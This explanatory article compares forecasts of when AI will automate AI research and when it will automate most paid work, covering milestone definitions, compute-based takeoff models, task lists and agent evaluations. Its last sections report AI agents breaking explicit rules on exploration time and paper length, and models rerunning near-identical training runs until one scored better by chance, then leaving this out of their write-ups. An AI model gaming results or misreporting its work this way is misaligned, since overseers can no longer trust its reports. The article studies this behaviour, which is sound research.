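# Forecasting the automation of AI research separately from the automation of the wider economy

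## What the two milestones are

Forecasters long gave a single date for the arrival of "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Several now give two dates. The first is for AI research automation, when AI does the work of improving AI software (coding, choosing experiments, interpreting results) and would continue with little or no loss if the human staff left. The second is for broad automation, when AI and machines do most paid work across the economy.

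Forecasting two dates is worthwhile if the events can happen at different times and the earlier one can bring the later one forward. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think AI research may well be automated before most other work. The research is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, automating it would give an AI company a large advantage over its rivals, and the companies have unmatched data on how their own staff work. AI that does this research could then speed up the development of machines able to do everything else. The opposing view is that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs, so the two dates would nearly coincide and one forecast would be enough.

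Much of the disagreement comes from wording. Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, wrote in *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026) that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. OpenAI's definition of AGI, which Cotra quotes in another post there, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This leaves unclear whether the systems must be doing the work or only be able to do it, and whether physical work counts.

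### Which work

The narrowest scope is research on AI software. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and gathering data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. The research group Epoch AI divides the same work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. This scope excludes chips because a company can use a better algorithm in its own research almost at once, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

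Research and development as a whole is much broader than AI research and includes chip design, medicine and materials. Writers who predict that AI will transform the economy "through R&D" usually mean this broader category. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes that prediction, citing an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an example of it. Three of the five benefits Amodei lists are research in biology, neuroscience and economics, none of which is AI research. An AI could take over every software experiment at an AI company while drug trials still had to wait for patients to enrol.

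The broadest definition covers all paid work, including nursing, cooking, driving and building. Many definitions, with little discussion, cover only remote work, meaning jobs a person can do entirely through a computer.

### What "automated" means

Even when the scope is fixed, "automated" can mean that AI could do the work, that AI does it, or that output would hardly fall if the humans left.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define "R&D automatability" as AI's ability to make, on its own, technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at an equal cost. The definition includes cost because employers would have little reason to use an AI that matched a researcher at a hundred times the salary. They add that automatability "does not imply automation", because slow diffusion or regulation can keep people in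 the job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats ability as a matter of degree. Its "capability" is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and its "efficiency" is the research output AI gets from a unit of computing power on the tasks it has already taken over. The paper separates them because a simpler model, in which more output per chip makes up for missing skill, oddly implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's early GPT models.

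Whether AI does the work also depends on deployment. In her Planned Obsolescence post on self-sufficient AI, Cotra points out that companies might have AI that could build and maintain power plants by operating robots, but still leave the job to people. If every human then died, the AI systems might struggle to build the robots in time to save the grid they run on. The deployment lag is the time between AI being able to do a kind of work and AI doing most of it.

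Figures on how much a company uses AI don't show how well the AI would do without the company's staff, though they are easy to misread that way. Chan and colleagues relate Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code passed 80% by May 2026, and that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The AI's work might be useful only because of the remaining fifth of the code or the human supervision.

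### Cotra's thresholds

Cotra bases her scale on that walkout and starts with the example of farming. Without tractors, weeders and combine harvesters, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. But if no human could do any farm work, the machines would sit idle and output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000. The two losses need not add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive.

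She then defines three thresholds. Let Y(H, A) be a sector's output with both humans and AI working, Y(0, A) its output without the humans, and Y(H, 0) its output without the AI. The table also includes a test Cotra used in her predictions for 2026.

| Threshold | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Y(0, A) > 0 | Machines alone produce something, however slowly |
| Parity | Y(0, A) > Y(H, 0) | Losing the AI would hurt more than losing the humans |
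| Slowdown under 25% | Y(0, A) > 0.75 × Y(H, A) | Without humans, more than three quarters of the pace remains |
| Supremacy | Y(0, A) > Y(H, A) | Output would rise if the humans left |

AI has already reached supremacy in chess. A computer alone wins more games per dollar than a team of a computer and a human, because the human can do no better than defer to the computer on every move.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra bases the 25% test on the leading AI company firing all its technical staff. She counts AI research as nearly fully automated if progress on relevant benchmarks then slows by less than a quarter. At such a company, she expects people to set goals that would take a human team years, and thousands of AI agents to run the experiments. She calls the number arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity, which is correct as long as losing the AI would slow progress by more than 25%,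 as it very likely would by then. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reserves "full automation" for a slowdown of only about 5%. It also restates parity as the point at which a company would do better to fire all the humans in a domain than to go back to the AI of 2020, so the forecaster doesn't have to picture an AI company with no AI at all.

The world could pass the adequacy milestone without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research to AI as soon as AI could barely manage it. In 2026, Cotra guessed that agents left alone with a company's research would get badly stuck within weeks, but she said she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI had already passed the threshold.

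Cotra applies the scale to the two domains she expects to set the pace for all the others, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers everything that goes into building and running AI systems, including chips, the factories that make them, the makers of factory equipment, and power plants. It leaves out parts of the economy such as schools and hospitals, but Cotra argues that supremacy in production would take such varied physical and scientific skills that humans would be worse than useless at practically any physical task with a measurable outcome. The later production milestones are therefore a fairly good proxy for AI being able to do most of the economy's work, though a poor guide to whether parents would still pay for a human teacher.

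### The Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses different milestones, which other forecasters often quote. An Automated Coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Superhuman AI Researcher falls between the two and adds research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives each milestone a test and a limit on computing power.

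| Milestone | Test, with the AI placed in the present day | Computing power allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Alone, it gets as much coding done as the company's human coders would without AI | 5% of the company's supply |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | It passes the coding test, and its research taste equals that of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the best researcher | 1% of the company's supply for research taste |
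| Top-expert-dominating AI | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs | Half of US AI computing power must suffice for any tenth of those jobs |

The Automated Coder corresponds to parity on Cotra's scale, but only for coding, which means that AI without humans would code as well as humans without AI. A company with an Automated Coder could still depend on its people to decide which experiments get its chips, so this milestone falls short of automating AI research. The Superhuman AI Researcher would complete that automation.

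Top-expert-dominating AI would leave human AI researchers with little to add. It is not the same as broad automation, although forecasters sometimes use it as a proxy. Its test covers jobs that people do through a computer, which excludes physical work on construction sites and in care homes. The test also concerns what AI could do after three months of preparation, so it doesn't count the time AI would take to be deployed.

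Readers have criticized both definitions. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that no company will face the choice that defines the Automated Coder, and that either option would ruin the business well before AI can do the work alone. Imagining the outcome therefore can't settle whether the milestone has been reached. A member of the team acknowledged the weaknesses but replied that all the alternatives they had considered seemed worse. Another reader proposed comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. Companies could measure that, but the result would depend on prices as much as on AI's ability.

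The word "virtually" is a problem in the definition of top-expert-dominating AI because the last few per cent of tasks may be far harder than the rest. The 95% figure puts a number on the word, though that number may be too low. Redwood Research worries that the remote-jobs test is weaker than its designers intended, and also requires the AI to beat the top human expert in any important research field that a person could work in remotely. Cotra sets a higher bar in Planned Obsolescence, asking for one system better at physics than Einstein and better at statecraft than Kissinger, at comparable time and cost. Three forecasters can therefore give different dates for a milestone with the same name even if they agree about how AI will progress.

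### Compute, substitution and takeoff

Forecasting models use a few technical quantities to estimate when these milestones will be reached. Training compute is the computing power used to train a model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. If a company uses four times as much training compute, and its new algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute grows twelvefold. By one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

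The AI Futures Project points out that estimating how much compute a better algorithm saves in reaching "the same result" requires first choosing a measure of capability on which the old and new models count as equal. The group also increasingly doubts that a single quantity of training compute determines what a model can do.

Experiment compute is the computing power a company uses for research trials, as opposed to training or running the model it releases. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it made up 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, with the other 10% going to final training runs. Automated researchers would need experiment compute just as human researchers do.

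How badly a shortage would hold them back depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which a producer uses two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose a laboratory has two equally important inputs, researchers (L) and experiment compute (E), and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the standard formula for output is 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/E). If compute stays fixed, ten times as many researchers raise output about 1.8-fold, a hundred times as many raise it 1.98-fold, and output can never exceed 2. With an elasticity of 2, the hundredfold increase raises output about thirtyfold, and there is no ceiling. The scarce input caps output in this way only when the elasticity is below 1. Economists also use "elasticity" by itself to mean the percentage change in an output when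 one input grows by 1%.

A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone arrives, and a takeoff is how fast AI progresses afterwards. In the AI Futures Project's model, the timeline runs up to the Automated Coder, and the takeoff runs from there to top-expert-dominating AI and beyond. Redwood Research explains that subtracting one published median date from another overestimates the length of a takeoff. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and those chances accumulate, so the median date for the later milestone is later than the typical gap would suggest. The steps are probably also linked, so if the first milestone comes early, the next is likely to follow it more quickly.

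## How forecasting models represent the split

A forecasting model gives separate dates for AI research automation and broad automation only if its builder has made one harder to reach than the other. The report that several later models build on used a single threshold for both.

### One requirement for everything

Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy, which she defined as raising economic growth about tenfold. The estimate assumed 2020 algorithms and a concerted attempt by developers over several years. She based it on comparisons with biological systems, such as the human brain, and on trends in machine learning. Her median was about 10³⁵ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) recaps the method.

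Cotra then projected the size of the largest training run in the same unit. She multiplied the money spent on the run by the FLOP each dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to 2020. The forecast date is the year this product passes the requirement.

Cotra's model uses a single training requirement for every kind of work, so AI research and accounting become automatable on the same day. Before then, AI can't speed up its own development in the model. An AI with a tenth of the required training does nothing to help design the next one, and Cotra extrapolated the price of computing from its past trend, with FLOP per dollar doubling every two and a half years.

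Davidson shows how to add a second threshold. Suppose some weaker AI needs 10³⁰ FLOP and AI able to do all cognitive work needs 10³⁶. Spending on training grows at 30% a year, and FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow at 40%. Because these are continuous growth rates, they add up to 110%, and at that pace a millionfold increase takes about 13 years. If the weaker AI can do AI research, the forecast now has two dates. But the first still does not affect the second, because the forecaster has fixed all the growth rates in advance.

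### From thresholds to curves

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) introduced the Full Takeoff Model, which replaces the thresholds with curves and lets partly capable AI speed up its own development. The model treats cognitive work as a large collection of small tasks, each of which AI can do above some level of effective compute. A cognitive task is anything a person could do remotely or does with the brain, which includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the physical work of fixing it.

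Davidson weights each task in the economy by what people earned doing it in 2020. "20% of tasks" means the tasks that accounted for 20% of pay that year. He weights research tasks by their share of research work, so 20% of research tasks and 20% of the economy's tasks are fractions of different totals.

AI can "readily perform" a task if adapting the workflow would be profitable and take an organisation less than a year. It can "readily automate" the task if there are also enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does it. Both terms describe what AI could do.

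Two points fix the curve for the economy. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10³² effective FLOP, and all of them after 10³⁶. The ratio between the two, which he calls the effective FLOP gap, is 10,000. He considers anything from about 10 to 100 million plausible, because the evidence is thin and its parts disagree:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which makes it roughly 100,000.
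- Among humans, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. Extrapolated "heroically", as he puts it, this suggests a gap of only 10 to 100.
- Some tasks may require training in which the AI works for a month before it learns whether it did well, while ten seconds is enough for others. That difference alone would make the gap more than 100,000.
- If companies find it awkward to automate part of a job, AI that can usefully take over a fifth of the work may already be close to doing all of it. The gap would then be smaller.

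The model's code derives the rest of the curve from the same two numbers. With the best-guess settings, AI can do 5% of tasks at about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 10% at 1.4 × 10³¹ and half at 5 × 10³³. If a user raises Davidson's estimate of the compute needed for the hardest tasks a thousandfold and leaves the 20% point unchanged, the code stretches the whole curve, and the requirement for the easiest 5% of tasks falls to about a twelfth of its previous value. Early automation then arrives sooner, although the user meant only to make the hardest tasks harder to automate. This affects the rest of the simulation because Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential and spend much more once AI can automate 6% of tasks.

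### Separate curves for research and for everything else

The model's core is a set of three production functions, which are formulas for calculating output from inputs. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute at a given level of automation. Goods and services have one automation level, and the two kinds of research share another. Davidson's research curve therefore covers chip design as well as AI software, so it is broader than AI research automation.

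The simulation repeats the following steps:

1. Multiply spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Read the share of research tasks that AI can do from one curve and the share of goods-and-services tasks from the other, and check that there are enough chips to run the AI.
3. Give those tasks to AI and move the human workers to the tasks that remain.
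4. Calculate the new output. Software research improves algorithms, hardware research makes computing cheaper, and a larger economy has more money to spend on chips.
5. Return to the first step with the new totals.

The gain from the third step depends on the share of tasks that AI takes over. If that share is x, the people it replaces move to the remaining tasks, and each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human labour. Automating half the tasks therefore at least doubles output. AI workers can also far outnumber the people they replace, which raises output further, but the tasks still done by humans limit the gain. Davidson's best guess for the strength of that limit is equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of two thirds. Output can then grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)³, which is eight when x is one half. The same formula applies to research output and to GDP. The full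 model adds inputs that neither people nor AI can replace, which are experiment compute in software research and machinery and equipment elsewhere.

The split comes from a parameter for how much easier research tasks are to automate than goods-and-services tasks. Davidson sets the training requirements for research "slightly lower" than those for the general economy. He writes that by the time AI can automate 20% of economic tasks, it may already have automated, for example, 40% of research tasks. If the economy's curve rose 20 percentage points with every tenfold increase in effective compute, this lead would mean that research tasks need about a tenth as much compute. That difference is modest compared with the 10,000-fold increase in compute between automating 20% of economic tasks and automating 100%.

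Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with parameters drawn from ranges, some of which made research much easier to automate than other work. When he varied the parameters one at a time, this difference had the fifth-largest effect on takeoff speed. The total training requirement and the effective FLOP gap had the largest effects.

Across the simulations, the median time for AI to go from 20% to 100% of tasks was 2.9 years in the general economy and 4.3 years in research. Research takes longer, even though it is the easier work, because it passes its 20% mark early, when AI is still giving researchers little help. The economy passes its 20% mark after AI has taken over much of the research and progress is already fast.

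### An illustrative case

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the two ends of the economy's curve. Assume both curves are straight lines with the slope just described. AI can then do 25% of goods-and-services tasks after a training run of about 1.8 × 10³² effective FLOP. Suppose the same AI can do 60% of research tasks, a larger lead than in Davidson's example. Automating a given share of research tasks then takes about 1/56 of the compute needed to automate the same share of goods-and-services tasks.

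| Effective compute (FLOP) | Research tasks AI can do | Other cognitive tasks AI can do | Minimum boost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 × 10³² | 60% | 25% | 2.5 times |
| 1.8 × 10³³ | 80% | 45% | 5 times |
| 1.8 × 10³⁴ | 100% | 65% | No human tasks left |
| 10³⁶ | 100% | 100% | No human tasks left |

Suppose next that human effort alone would multiply effective compute by 2.5 a year, with better algorithms and chips doubling it and higher spending supplying the rest. The hundredfold increase from the first row to the third would then take five years. With AI doing 60% of research tasks, algorithms and chips improve 2.5 times as fast, and the increase takes about two years and four months. If AI could do only 25% of research tasks, as a single curve for all work would imply, the increase would take four years.

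This arithmetic holds the boost constant. In the full model, the boost grows as AI takes over more tasks, while diminishing returns and scarce experiment compute counteract that growth.

When research automation is complete in this example, people are still needed for 35% of other cognitive tasks. Automating those tasks requires another 56-fold increase in effective compute, which fully automated research would help to achieve. Even the last row does not represent broad automation, because neither curve includes physical work.

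Research comes first here because the person who set the parameter chose that order. Someone who thinks research judgement is among the last things AI will learn could move the research curve the other way, and AI could then do half of the economy's tasks before half of the research tasks. That order can't hold at full automation, though, because AI researchers are part of the economy, and an AI that can do every cognitive task can also do theirs. The view that broad automation will come first therefore has to be about most work, or about what employers actually use AI for.

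Davidson's model leaves out deployment lag, the delay between AI being able to do a task and actually being used for it. He expects this lag to be shorter in AI research and chip production than in the wider economy, because they face fewer regulations and no wary customers. He also leaves out the automation of research in other fields, such as medicine. The growth rates he used are out of date, and the AI Futures Project points out that both computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he expected.

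### Where later models draw the line

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the whole economy in which effective compute determines the share of labour tasks that AI can do. Its developers describe this set of tasks as simple and static, and the model does not distinguish between manual and cognitive work.

The AI Futures Project instead models AI software research in detail. It estimates the compute requirement by extrapolating AI's performance on coding tasks of increasing length, rather than by comparison with the brain. Its milestones for general ability are "calculated very roughly" from research ability. The model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy, and one of the group's forecasters raises the estimated chance of a fast takeoff by hand, partly to compensate.

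METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a simplified version of that model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), with eight parameters instead of 33. It has a single S-shaped curve, for AI research tasks, which approaches 100% without reaching it. The model can therefore be used to date 99% automation, as in the title, but not complete automation. Going from half of the tasks to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, depending on the setting. Davidson's curves do reach 100%, as does the AI Futures Project's curve for coding, which levels off at 105% by default, a figure that METR considers somewhat arbitrary. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the first 99% of tasks and still disagree about whether full automation ever arrives.

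The most recent of these models, from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), has more than two kinds of work. It links several research sectors, so that progress or automation in one makes research in the others more productive. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, a far wider split than in Davidson's 2023 example.

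| Model | Where the split lies | What it models | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | One set of labour tasks for the whole economy | Automation, output and the reinvestment of that output in AI | Productivity growth unrelated to AI; new kinds of task |
| AI Futures Project | Research ability in detail, general ability by rough conversion | AI software research, with coding and research taste as separate skills | Automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy |
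| METR | Research side only | The share of AI research tasks that AI can do | Research taste as a separate skill; feedback from the economy |
| Davidson and colleagues | A separate level of automation for each research sector | Feedback between research sectors, and from economic output to research funding | In the simulation described above, the date at which AI reaches the assumed levels |

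## Which abilities each milestone requires

In Davidson's model, research tasks are slightly easier to automate than the economy's other tasks, but a forecaster who disagrees can reverse this setting. Either choice reflects a belief about which abilities each kind of work requires. AI research would be automated first if an AI could do everything an AI researcher does while still lacking an ability that most other jobs require.

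### Why AI research might be easier

AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the job as optimising complex software, designing and testing experiments in model training, and building user interfaces for the models. The essay argues that much of this reduces to software engineering. If so, an AI that can write and run code could attempt most of the job without a robot body.

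Computers can also check many of the results. Ramez Naam explains in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that when a program can check answers almost perfectly, developers can generate unlimited training data without waiting for people or the physical world. He says this applies to chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of programming, but not to the less clear-cut parts of software work, such as understanding what people want from a program.

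*When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of this checkable kind that Anthropic gives each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

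AI companies have plenty of data on AI research because their own staff do it. A researcher who works with a coding agent leaves a transcript of the problem, the attempts and the outcome, and Anthropic already uses such transcripts to compare Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers. A developer would have to persuade another organisation to share similar records of legal or hospital work.

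The last premise is about what developers choose to train. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Daniel Paleka argues that everyone serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research. He sees little reason for a company to automate anything else while extra effort still speeds up that research, except to earn or raise money. He thinks this is why coding agents were basically the only competent agents in 2025, since the industry is small and can't have many priorities.

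Paleka calls this view "differential automation". Developers work on AI research tasks all the time, so they find easy gains there quickly, and automation should advance fairly steadily. Other work gets less attention until AI research is automated, and then companies turn to it quickly. A teacher or a novelist would therefore experience a more abrupt change than an AI researcher. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential on work unrelated to AI research.

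His view also depends on how models now gain abilities. Between 2019 and 2023, training on more and more internet text improved models at everything at once, whether or not anyone had planned it. Since then, developers have relied more on carefully chosen data and practice tasks, which mostly improve the skills they target. Paleka thinks practice on some tasks may still improve performance on others, but he doubts the gains will be as general as before, because the remaining skills are more specialised.

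This argument is about effort, so it would put AI research first even if every job were equally hard. It also implies that the second date follows soon after the first. OpenAI's stated goals are consistent with this argument. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

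### Why other jobs might come first

In a 2025 Epoch AI article on broad automation and R&D, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the idea that AI will automate science first and everything else afterwards. They think this idea comes from picturing a scientist's job as mostly abstract reasoning, which AI is good at.

To test that picture, they took the tasks of medical scientists from O\*NET, a US database that breaks jobs into tasks and scores each task's importance. They then guessed which tasks an AI could do with abstract reasoning alone, which they defined as purely linguistic, logical or mathematical abilities. This includes writing reports, coding and proving theorems.

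| Importance | Task | Is abstract reasoning enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Follow safety procedures with toxic materials | No |
| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases, pesticides and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease, prevention and treatment | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse organ, tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardise drug doses and methods of immunisation and manufacture | Yes |
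| 78 | Develop research methods and instruments, analyse data, present findings | No |
| 78 | Teach medicine and laboratory procedures | Yes |
| 77 | Study animal and human health | No |
| 75 | Write journal articles | Yes |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes |
| 73 | Investigate the causes and spread of diseases or parasites | No |
| 70 | Use spectrometers, electron microscopes and similar equipment | No |
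| 67 | Confer with officials, industry and doctors on health standards | Yes |
| 60 | Advise doctors, educators and researchers | Yes |

Six of the 14 tasks got a "yes", and only one of those six was among the five most important. Weighting the tasks by importance lowers the share only from 43% to 40%.

Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use, and those that require someone to be physically present. They conclude from the results that much of research involves physical work and "advanced agency". To take over research entirely, an AI would have to operate ordinary computer programs, coordinate with human teams, complete long, complex projects, and handle equipment. They expect that an AI with those skills would already have automated a large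 share of the general workforce. They also think ordinary office work is the more profitable target for AI companies, which contradicts Paleka's premise about priorities.

The labels are rough because they are guesses by two people and a language model. They also reflect the AI of early 2025. Agents now operate computers for hours at a time, so the need for more than abstract reasoning is less of an obstacle than it was then.

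### How much of this applies to AI software research

Six of the eight tasks marked "no" in the medical table involve toxic materials, living things, tissue samples or laboratory instruments, and these obstacles do not exist at an AI company. The other two, planning studies and developing research methods, are as central to AI research as they are to medicine.

AI research may even be automated before more common jobs, because some of those jobs require physical work. Erdil and Barnett give retail workers, real estate agents and IT professionals as examples of the more common jobs. Retail workers stock shelves and estate agents show people round houses, so a shortage of capable robots would delay the automation of both jobs but not of AI software research.

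Their comparison is also uneven, because it compares the *full* automation of research with the automation of *a large share* of other jobs. The last few tasks in a difficult job may well take longer to automate than the average task in easier ones. This could be true of the last few tasks in AI research even if AI had been doing nine tenths of the work for years.

The objection applies to AI software research only where it concerns agency and long-context coherence, the ability to keep a long project consistent with its goals, instructions and earlier results. Even if these skills are hard, on Paleka's argument AI research would still be automated first, because developers would train the skills on research tasks before any others. Favaro and Clark reply to a related objection, that choosing which problems to work on matters most and remains a human skill. They argue that most AI progress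 needs little of this skill. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this kind of work.

### What AI researchers do all day

Knowing which tasks make up an AI researcher's job helps in judging these replies. The closest occupation in O\*NET, computer and information research scientist, has only 15 tasks. The first, analysing problems and developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

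Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. The categories follow the research cycle: choosing a direction, designing an approach, building the code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, who compiled the list, split a task in two whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. They divided tasks that call for research taste especially finely, because people disagree most about those. Even the category for running experiments, which includes maintaining large computer clusters, is mostly work at a screen.

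The ratings from 0 to 5 describe how the work is divided between AI and people. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person corrects and approves the result. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

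Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective. Their average would also be hard to interpret, because nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before AI research speeds up sharply. For example, AI systems may never need to write summary memos for one another, and they may do research differently from humans.

OpenAI has used the framework to classify its coding agents' work. Help Net Security reports that use of the agents grew across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but that high-level planning remained rare. A later update from OpenAI, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often the agents finish a task on their own. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

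Success varied widely by type of work. The table below adds figures from the same update, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Its rows mix single tasks with broad categories.

| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed alone |
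|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (category) | 69% |
| Analysis (category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs models for users | 25% |

All of this work is digital, yet the success rates range from 25% to 79%, so digital tasks are not necessarily easy for the agents. Programming, supposedly their strongest skill, is at the bottom of the table. This may be because the code that serves a company's models has to fit a large live system whose requirements nobody has fully written down. The figures also depend on which tasks researchers delegated. Researchers may have given the agents harder work as the models improved, in which case the rise since March understates the progress.

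OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the core ideas behind its recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, safety researchers attributed all the main ideas to humans, as did researchers in post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. Staff in pretraining, the earlier stage, had developed some solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one of them said an agent had suggested important ideas.

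### Open-ended research

Agents do far better when a research problem comes with an automatic score. In one experiment, Anthropic gave nine Claude agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The scale ran from 0, if the strong model did no better than its supervisor, to 1, if it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

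*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research tasks that had no automatic score. The tasks were the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when new data in a table differ from the old. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing power for experiments. It had access to the web, but the original findings weren't online. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

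The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had nevertheless done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, needing human help only with a few practical matters such as credentials and a bug in their software. The agents' initial hypotheses were also similar to the original authors'. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

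The agents first ran into trouble when they had to judge those hypotheses. They dropped promising ideas after small tests on data they had picked or made up themselves. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims but kept the same research design. They also broke explicit rules on how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

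This fairly directly supports Erdil and Barnett's point about long projects. Losing track of instructions, misusing a budget and failing to abandon a bad plan would also ruin the work of a lawyer or a project manager. On this evidence, AI research is no easier to automate than other long professional work. Many computer jobs with shorter, more repetitive tasks require less skill at avoiding these mistakes, so AI could take over some of those jobs before it can do all of a researcher's.

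Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. They suggest that AI reviewers could help train better agents if the reviewers can tell good research from bad. This experiment can't show whether they can, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

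*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation that combined an open-ended search with a numerical result. Epoch AI asked models to invent a post-training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

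GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain over a strong baseline, or 35% if one ignores how much its method slowed training. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups or left it out. A person would therefore have to check everything they reported, which removes much of the benefit of delegating research to them.

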